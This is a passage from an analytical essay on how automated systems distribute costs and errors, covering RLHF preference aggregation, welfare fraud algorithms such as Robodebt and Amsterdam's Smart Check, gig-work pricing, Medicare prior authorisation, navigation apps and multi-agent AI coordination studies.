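X wins 57% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher and the chatbot learns to give X to everyone. The minority gets nothing, and the average value is only 0.24 when it could have been 0.42. The minority cares three times as much as the majority about which answer it gets, but this barely affects the comparisons, because even people with a mild preference choose the answer they prefer 95% of the time.

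Measuring the strength of people's preferences would solve the problem here, but not always. If the minority were only 10% of users, X would also have the higher average, 0.36 to 0.18. To protect a minority that small, a developer would need to optimise something other than the average.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a fairer division in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method sorts people into groups by their choices, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In experiments with language models small by today's standards, it raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, without making the majority worse off.

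A fairer division sometimes leaves the majority worse off. It didn't have to in one of the experiments, where most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, because a short positive review satisfies both. In the example of X and Y, the chatbot does best for the worst-served group by giving X two thirds of the time and Y one third, which is worth 0.3 to each group. The majority therefore gets 0.3 instead of 0.4. The average, also 0.3, is 29% below the best possible average but still higher than the 0.24 from ordinary RLHF, which the developer would otherwise have used.

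Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far pooled training can fall short even when the only goal is a high average. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. In the example above, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.24 = 1.75. They prove that for large β the distortion can be at least about β, both for RLHF and for direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

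Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. Its distortion is at most about β/2, and Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee better from such data. But this guarantee applies to the average and does not protect any particular group. With only X and Y to choose from, Nash learning would still pick X, because X wins 57% of comparisons.

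Better data would help more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that finding the policy with the best average reward requires information about the people who made the comparisons, and that even a little of it can help substantially. A developer who knows which choices came from the same person can start to tell the two groups apart.

If the chatbot can also tell the two groups apart, it can give X to the majority and Y to the minority. The average rises to 0.60 and both groups get what they want, so the price of fairness is zero. But some answers have to be the same for everyone. If a city council asks a model to write one public notice, residents who wanted Y will get the same notice as those who wanted X.

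## Who pays when a cost-saving public system is wrong

A lender that refuses a good customer loses some profit, so even a selfish lender has a reason to avoid that mistake. A benefits agency may lose only the cost of a letter when it accuses an honest claimant. How many honest people it accuses depends on how bad it thinks a false accusation is, and on whether it counts the harm to the claimant.

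### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and overpays 2% of them. Its software catches 80% of those 2,000 people and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It therefore flags 6,500 people, of whom 4,900 were paid correctly. About three quarters of the flags are false positives because the agency pays far more people correctly than it overpays.

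Each overpayment the agency recovers is worth £2,000, and each review costs it £50. It recovers £3.2 million, spends £325,000 on reviews and reports a net gain of £2.875 million. But if lost time, stress and late payments cost each of the 4,900 innocent people it reviews £700, they lose £3.43 million in total, more than the agency gains.

The agency can reduce this harm by choosing a different threshold. Let p be the chance that it has overpaid a claimant, R the sum it would recover, c the cost of a review and H the harm to an innocent person. Flagging the claimant is worthwhile when

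p × R > c + (1 − p) × H, which means p > (c + H) ÷ (R + H)

An agency that sets H at zero should flag anyone with more than a 2.5% chance of having been overpaid. Setting H at £700 raises the threshold to about 28%. The 6,500 people in the example might fall into two bands.

| Chance of overpayment | People | Innocent | Agency's net gain | Net gain less harm to the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
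| 55% | 2,000 | 900 | £2.10m | £1.47m |
| 11% | 4,500 | 4,000 | £0.78m | −£2.03m |
| Both bands | 6,500 | 4,900 | £2.88m | −£0.56m |

The software is useful for the first band and harmful for the second. An agency that ignores H will review both, because the second band also brings in money.

Automation makes this problem worse. If it cuts the cost of a review from £50 to £5, the threshold for an agency that ignores H falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. The average claimant's 2% chance of having been overpaid is now above the threshold, so the agency could profit from challenging people at random. If the agency counts H, at £700, the threshold falls only from 28% to 26%.

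These figures also favour the agency because they count the £3.2 million as a gain, when it is a transfer from overpaid claimants to taxpayers. Without it, the scheme costs society £3.755 million in reviews and harm to innocent people. To offset that, each of the 1,600 recoveries would have to do about £2,350 worth of other good, perhaps by discouraging fraud or maintaining public support for welfare. Many people would also reasonably say that a fraudster's loss shouldn't count, but that doesn't apply to claimants who were overpaid because of an honest mistake on a form or the agency's own error.

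### Averaged incomes in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. The department then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, it asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

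Suppose Lucy earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The department averages her earnings over the year and treats her as having earned A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it concludes that it overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have steady earnings.

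The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone like Lucy might have needed payslips that were several years old. The department made c in the formula very small by having claimants do the checking, and nobody counted that work under H. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, wrote that officials gave little thought to its effects on recipients during a "quest for savings".

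Some officials already knew about the problem, so better data would not have prevented this. The Department of Social Services received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another misled the Ombudsman, who in 2017 judged the scheme consistent with the law. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law.

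*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government later cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid. By then, some people had gone without food and some had taken their own lives, according to The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

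The scheme did not save money either. Field reports in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that Robodebt was part of a package the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister for government services quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that it had instead produced a net cost of about A$565 million. The New Daily puts the cost to the government after further legal action at more than A$2.4 billion.

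Much of that came from court cases, which forced the government to pay for some of the harm it had left out. The first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and Field reports that 54% of the payments were under A$300. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it provides another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Compensation of this kind arrives many years late and goes only to people who know to ask for it. About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, so the average is A$3,800 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

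### Childcare benefits and Smart Check in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that the harm to people an agency flags depends heavily on what the agency does next. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who might be committing fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

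The tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error, so a flag could cost a family a great deal. If a false positive in the earlier example cost an innocent person £20,000 instead of £700, the threshold would rise from 28% to 91%. Few algorithms can identify many people with that much certainty. An agency in this position has to make its mistakes less harmful, for instance by continuing to pay people while it investigates and reclaiming only the sum in dispute.

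Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they designed Smart Check, an algorithm meant to take over from the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age.

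It was still biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

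The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This choice took the harm to claimants seriously, but the measure captured only how evenly that harm was spread, so a system that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would have passed.

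To correct the bias, the city retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors and more to those in which Western applicants had. On old applications, this closed most of the gap. But when the city used the new version on real applicants between June and August 2023, it was more likely to flag Dutch people wrongly than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. It also led to more investigations, while the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the tool as out of use.

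Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. This threshold was less strict than it sounds beside 28%, because more than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. If a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case deserves investigation when half of all cases do, the same evidence means a chance of about 9% when only 7% do. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

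A council of benefit recipients and advocates had made a similar point in March 2022, writing that it was "disproportionate" to screen everyone with an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway but, to its credit, ran its first test without any consequences for applicants, shared its code and results with journalists, and stopped within months of finding that the live system didn't work. Australia kept Robodebt going for almost three years after heavy public criticism began.

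### When a wrong refusal saves money

An agency gains nothing from investigating an innocent person if it ends up clearing them. But it saves money when it wrongly denies a benefit, as a health insurer does when it denies a valid claim.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults whose income is no more than R624. People have to apply online, and the social security agency checks them every month against government databases and bank records. Suppose Thandi has no income, but her brother sends her R650 for a bus ticket to a funeral. The bank check counts this as income, and because it is R26 above the limit, she loses the grant that month.

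In January 2025, High Court judge Twala (2025) ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the online-only rule and both kinds of automated check were unfair and unreasonable. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. Twala agreed that a large public programme needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the state was using these safeguards to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but had budgeted for at most 10.5 million.

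The number of wrong refusals is uncertain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million after stricter rules took effect in April 2022, but those rules also lowered the income limit, so many of the refusals were correct under the rules. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. With the grant then at R350 a month, rejecting that many people would have saved the state almost R19 billion a year. However, the estimate came from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not from checking individual cases.

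The same organisations told the appeal court that 99% of appeals fail, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. That failure rate is very weak evidence that the original decisions were right, because the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. Someone like Thandi could not have explained the bus ticket.

If a wrong refusal is k times as bad as a wrong payment, an agency should pay anyone whose chance of being eligible is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If a month without food money is four times as bad as wasting R370, it is 20%. An agency that gives no weight to wrong refusals would pay only people it is certain are eligible.

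The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer argued that expanding the grant would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion and take money from other priorities (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). That is a serious reason to set a lower grant or a lower income limit, which voters can see and dispute, but a poor reason to keep checks that save money by making mistakes. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, and the government was waiting for the judgment before finalising a permanent replacement for the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The High Court's ruling does not make automated decisions unlawful in themselves, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

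Australia has been extending automated assessment to decisions about how much support people need. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, warns that putting an algorithm in control of the National Disability Insurance Scheme will damage people's lives. The article draws on interviews with plan managers, who help disabled people manage their funding. They know the scheme well, but they aren't neutral, because the minister had just accused plan managers of poor service and conflicts of interest and announced that the government would select a panel of approved ones. Their warning is also a prediction, not a count of mistakes. In aged care, a standard assessment tool similarly sorts older Australians who need help at home into funding levels.

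When a system sets an amount, the same prediction of a person's needs can justify a larger or smaller budget, depending on how bad underfunding is considered to be compared with overfunding. Suppose a disabled woman will probably need between A$40,000 and A$80,000 of support, with every amount in that range equally likely. If each dollar of underfunding is three times as bad as a dollar of overfunding, the best budget is A$70,000, which would be enough in three quarters of cases. If the two are equally bad, the best budget is A$60,000. If underfunding counts for nothing, it is A$40,000, which will almost certainly be too little.

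### Fraud, delay and human error

Agencies have good reasons to check claims and to use computers to do it. A fraudster takes money that could have gone to someone in need, and R1 billion lost to fraud would pay the South African grant to about 225,000 people for a year. Some fraudsters steal from claimants directly. In November 2026 the South African news site GroundUp reported how people can use Facebook advertisements to hijack grants.

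Delay hurts claimants as well. South Africa launched its grant within months of the first pandemic lockdown, which Twala accepted was swift, and more than 16 million people benefited early on. About 15 million people are now on the system, and the government's lawyers told the appeal court that having officials process them would cause "administrative paralysis".

Rough arithmetic partly supports them. If a caseworker can check 30 files a day for 220 days a year, checking 15 million people every month would take about 27,000 caseworkers. But people whom the computer approves don't need a caseworker. About 6.5 million people on the system do not receive the grant, and about 1,000 caseworkers could review each of them once a year. Automation also has not ended delays. Both sides agreed in the High Court that 10% to 15% of successful applicants go unpaid in any given month, although the government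 said the number had fallen.

Appeals, the government's other answer to wrongful refusals, make claimants do the work of finding the agency's mistake. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* also found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly among people on benefits.

Caseworkers make many mistakes too. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Until 2007 the city sent someone to every applicant's home. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She had to go to court to get her benefits back.

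An algorithm should therefore have to outperform caseworkers, but it need not be perfect. Smart Check didn't meet that standard, since it led to more investigations without finding problems much more often. A caseworker who averaged incomes would have harmed a few hundred people before somebody noticed, whereas Robodebt applied the same bad rule to hundreds of thousands. But an agency that is willing to correct a rule in software can correct it for everybody at once.

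### The prioritisation paradox

Even an agency that makes no mistakes may have too little money for everyone who qualifies. Many agencies respond by ranking people and helping those at the top. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) argue that the scarcity that leads agencies to rank people also makes the relative differences between groups largest.

They compare two methods. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next. When the money runs out partway through a category, its members have equal chances, and everyone below them gets nothing. Under weighted prioritisation, each category receives a fixed share of the places. If category i has nᵢ members and weight wᵢ, and there are B places, each member's chance is

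wᵢB ÷ (nᵢ × sum of all weights), up to a maximum of 1

In an invented example, a city has 1,000 homeless people, 200 in families and 800 single adults. It houses families first, without considering who is a refugee. But half of the 200 refugees are in families, compared with an eighth of the 800 other people.

| Places | Refugees housed | Others housed | Difference | Refugees' relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
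| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0 times |
| 600 | 75% | 56% | 19 points | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5 points | 4 times |
| 20 | 5% | 1.25% | 3.75 points | 4 times |

When the city cuts the number of places from 200 to 20, refugees still get homes at four times the rate of people who are not refugees. The difference in percentage points shrinks, so an official who looks at that figure may think the city has become much fairer. Reserving half the places for single adults would reduce the ratio to about 1.8 in both of the last two rows.

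Moon and Guha find a milder version of this pattern in data from a large North American city. If the city can house 5% of its shelter residents and puts families first, 5.5% of refugees get a home, compared with 4.4% of other residents, so refugees have a 26% better chance. Giving families a weight of 0.7 and single adults 0.3 halves that advantage to 13%.

How alarming this is depends on which figures we compare. In the same city, 94.5% of refugees and 95.6% of others would go without, a difference of about 1%. If families do need housing more urgently, they should have a better chance of getting it, and the weighted method narrows the gap by giving some of the families' places to single adults. Moon and Guha do not reject prioritisation, and they acknowledge studying only simple versions of both methods over a single round. Their stronger point is that governments often confuse efficient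 targeting with "doing more with less".

A smaller budget can also make a mistake in the ranking more harmful. If the invented city has 600 places and wrongly records a family as single adults, the family has about a 50% chance of a home. With 200 places, the family has almost no chance, while every other family gets a home. If the city bought a better ranking tool and used it to justify cutting places from 600 to 200, it would have to halve the number of these mistakes to keep the harm from them the same.

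## When one party's system shifts costs to workers, patients and residents

A city that leaves people homeless has to answer to voters, but a private company may never hear from the people made worse off by its software, because they don't elect its directors and often don't buy its products. We have to count what happens to them too to know whether such a system saves anything overall.

Suppose scheduling software cuts two hours from Priya's shift in a shop, during which she would have had nothing to do. She earns £12 an hour, so the shop saves £24, and the software would report that saving however the cut affects her. If she hears two weeks ahead and works those hours elsewhere for the same pay, nobody loses and the £24 is a gain. If she hears on the day and has no use for the free time, the £24 is a transfer from her to the shop. If she has also paid a childminder £15 for those hours,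 that £15 is an external cost on top of the transfer.

### Shift scheduling and the Gap experiment

Retail scheduling software usually starts with sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, explain that the software adjusts these numbers for trends and the weather, converts the forecast into hours of work, and assigns the hours to full-time staff first. It then spreads the rest thinly across part-timers, who are usually available for more hours than the shop needs.

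In a 2016 survey, 80% of American hourly workers had hours that changed from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Two fifths knew their schedule a week or less in advance. Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020), in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, found that unstable schedules were associated with poor sleep among more than 16,000 retail and food workers. *Maternal exposure to work schedule unpredictability and child behavior* linked mothers' unpredictable schedules to behaviour problems in their children. People with unstable schedules may differ from other workers in more than their schedules, so these studies don't prove that the schedules caused these problems. If they did, some of the harm falls on children who have no connection with the employer.

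Retailers reply that customer numbers vary and that paying idle staff is wasteful. Some evidence supports them, as earlier research found that matching staff to customers is important for a store's profits. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers*, standard theory would predict that limiting managers' flexibility lowers sales and profits, even if it makes employees happier.

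Williams and colleagues tested this at Gap, the American clothing chain. The company first told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager can cancel a few hours before they start. The researchers then randomly chose 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to make further changes from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers in those 19 stores tried to give people the same shifts each week, with standard start and finish times. They offered some part-timers a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Some stores also received extra staff at busy times.

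The early report put the increase in median sales at 7%. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, puts it at 3.3%, along with a 1.8% fall in hours of labour, which together raised sales per hour worked by 5.1%. The experiment covered only one company and can't show which of the changes it tested was responsible, but it is good evidence that Gap's usual schedules were not the most profitable available.

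One reason is that customers caused less of the instability than retailers assume. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions and deliveries at short notice. One manager recalled using 70 hours of staff time to prepare for an executive's visit that never happened.

Workers also benefited, though perhaps not all of them. *Study finds small scheduling improvements boost health and well-being* (2019) reports that sales staff slept better. The 77 part-timers who received the soft guarantee went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26. But in the spring of 2016, when the programme was at its peak, the average employee worked 18.3 hours a week in the stores with steadier schedules and 19.9 in the others. At $12 an hour, that is about $19 less a week, and around half of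 the part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. Some of the company's gain may therefore have come at the expense of staff who would have preferred the old schedule and the extra pay.

HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling, and the company cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended. This is surprising if unstable schedules cost it money. A likely explanation is that one department can also shift costs to another. A marketing team that moves a promotion from Friday to Wednesday is judged on the promotion, while the store manager has to rearrange dozens of hours of work.

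### Uber's dynamic pricing

Uber used to base British fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the effects in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), using records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from 258 drivers who had used their legal right to obtain their data from Uber.

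Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. On that definition, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and on that definition pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. The first figure fell by 14% and the second by 3%, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Together they imply that Uber was paying drivers for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs.

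Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable. Binns and colleagues found that its average share of a trip was still 25%, but that the median had risen to 29% and that Uber took more than half of some fares. It also took a larger share of expensive trips, which doesn't show up in a simple average of the percentages. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17.

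Before its other costs, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour a driver worked in the two years to February 2022. Between March 2023 and October 2024 it kept £11.70, a rise of 38%. The first period included the pandemic, and inflation probably accounts for some of the rise.

The study couldn't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides changed at the same time. The drivers also volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns against dynamic pay, so they may have had more complaints than most. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

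Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* reports that Uber's reason for varying its commission was to match the supply of drivers to demand. Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the study's figures, and that its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in three months. With about 100,000 drivers, that is roughly £10,000 each, but the average doesn't show how many hours they worked or whether they used to earn more.

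A better defence is that having many drivers waiting gives passengers quicker rides. One driver in the study thought this had happened, although the researchers didn't measure passengers' waits. Doubling the number of waiting cars shortens the average journey to a passenger by about 29%, according to the square-root rule that RAND used for fire engines. If 300 people an hour each wait 6 minutes when 100 cars are free, a second 100 cars would save them about 530 minutes an hour. The extra drivers would spend 6,000 minutes an hour waiting. Even if shorter pick-ups save the working drivers another 530 minutes, the time saved is far less than the time spent waiting, but Uber pays for none of the waiting. People outside the company also bear the pollution and congestion from cars that circle without passengers.

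The legal scholar Veena Dubal, whom Binns and colleagues quote, calls this kind of work "algorithmic gamblification" because drivers can't tell what the next job will pay. She also argues that companies can use data about each worker to pay people different wages for similar work. Suppose Ali would accept £9 for a trip and Ben would accept £12. If a company needs both drivers and has to offer them the same price, it must pay each of them £12. If it can predict what each will accept, it can pay Ali £9 and keep the other £3. The same two trips take place, so unless passengers pay less, the £3 is a transfer from Ali to the company.

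The study shows that pay varies by trip, but not that Uber sets it according to what each driver will accept, though Uber's chief executive told investors that the company wanted to target trips at drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. The unpredictability may also fade. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 was useless for predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as such models had before the change.

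In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International took the dispute to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports the organisation's claim that British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The claimants also argue that the pay system breaches privacy law, according to Booth (2026) in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

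### Health insurers and Medicare's WISeR programme

Whether refusing to pay for a treatment saves anything depends on what the treatment was worth and what the patient does next. Suppose Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, refuses to cover a $5,000 procedure.

| After the refusal | Medicare | Patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient goes without a procedure worth $1,000 to them | +$5,000 | −$1,000 | +$4,000 |
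| Patient goes without a procedure worth $8,000 to them | +$5,000 | −$8,000 | −$3,000 |
| Patient pays for the procedure | +$5,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |

Medicare records the same saving in all three cases, but the refusal creates a gain in the first, does more harm than good in the second, and only shifts the cost to someone else in the third.

The best-known lawsuit over such refusals concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They claimed that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps families and care providers to plan and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a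 federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed.

If the families' figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90% reversal rate may overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if 10% of the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong, about 1,000 patients would lose care they were entitled to, roughly 55 times as many as won on appeal.

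Medicare began a pilot called WISeR on 1 January 2026. Under it, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that private technology companies review the requests, and that the government invited them to use AI. The companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

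There is a reasonable case for checking. Yaver (2026) opposes the programme in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to provide too many. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal officials argue advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. But a count of unpaid requests is weak evidence for this, because every row of the table would count as a success.

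The programme has two main safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The lost payment is too weak a deterrent on its own. Suppose a company earns $500 for each refusal that stands, 10% of wrongly refused patients appeal, and 80% of those win. A wrong refusal still earns the company an average of $460. To remove that profit, Medicare would have to fine the company about $5,750 for each overturned refusal. Paying the same fee for every review, whatever the result, would be simpler.

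The government also supervises the companies, and between January and March it sent letters to four of the six questioning backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages that show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. After a second release in October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. The foundation is a campaign group, but the warning letters came from the agency that runs the programme.

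Delay harms patients even when their requests succeed, and someone in pain suffers much more from it than the companies do. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives took a step towards blocking the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Patients in the six states still needed approval in November.

### Navigation apps and residential streets

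A navigation app that finds each driver the fastest route can send heavy traffic past people's homes. Suppose 1,000 cars travel to a bridge each morning. The main road takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 100 cars on it, so it takes 20 minutes if everyone uses it. A route through side streets always takes 15 minutes. The app sends cars that way until the two routes are equally fast, which happens when 500 cars use each. Every driver now takes 15 minutes, saving 5,000 minutes in total.

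That is the operator's defence, and it is a good one as far as drivers are concerned. But if the noise and danger from each passing car are as bad for residents as losing 8 minutes between them, residents lose the equivalent of 4,000 minutes.

| Cars on the side streets | Drivers' saving (minutes) | Residents' loss (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 | 4,025 | 2,800 | 1,225 |
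| 500 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 350, after the town slows the streets | 3,500 | 2,800 | 700 |

In this example, the gain from the app is larger than the external cost it imposes, but it would be larger still if only 350 cars took the side streets. The app sends more because it compares only the journey times of the two routes. If each car did more than 10 minutes' worth of harm, the diversion would leave people worse off overall.

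Residents who can't change the app may be able to change what it responds to. *POTs* (2018), by Rebekah Overdorf and co-authors, calls tools for doing this Protective Optimization Technologies. In its model, a system observes inputs x, such as traffic speeds, and chooses its settings θ to maximise its own objective:

θ* = the value of θ that maximises U(x; θ)

The people affected have a different measure of what is good for society, B(θ). They look for feasible, inexpensive changes to x that will lead the system to a θ* with a higher B. Their optimisation problem contains the system's own, because they have to predict how the system will respond to each change.

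In the example, the town could, without the app owner's permission, use speed bumps to lengthen the side route from 15 minutes to 16.5. The app would then send only 350 cars that way. Leonia, a New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, went further in 2018 and closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour.

Such countermeasures have drawbacks. The speed bumps protect residents but reduce the net gain from 1,000 minutes to 700 (last row of the table), because they slow every driver. A toll worth 1.5 minutes of a driver's time would divert the same number of cars and achieve the full net gain of 1,225 minutes, because the town would keep the money. Residents could also send the app false reports of accidents, which takes little effort but could mislead an ambulance driver. Whoever designs the countermeasure also decides what B includes. If B includes only one town's residents,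 the best plan may be to send the traffic through the next town.

### AI agents that act for one user

People increasingly use AI agents for tasks such as booking and buying in places where other people's agents are doing the same. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when these agents have to share something. Across 77 simulated scenarios of four kinds, they compared a single agent serving everyone (a "coordinator") with teams in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested, when the agents in a team could send each other messages or comments.

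| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The fourth kind involved group meals and trips, where one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. In all four settings, separate agents reduced the total benefit to the group rather than just shifting it between users.

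Part of the problem was that agents left the work to others. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% when teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

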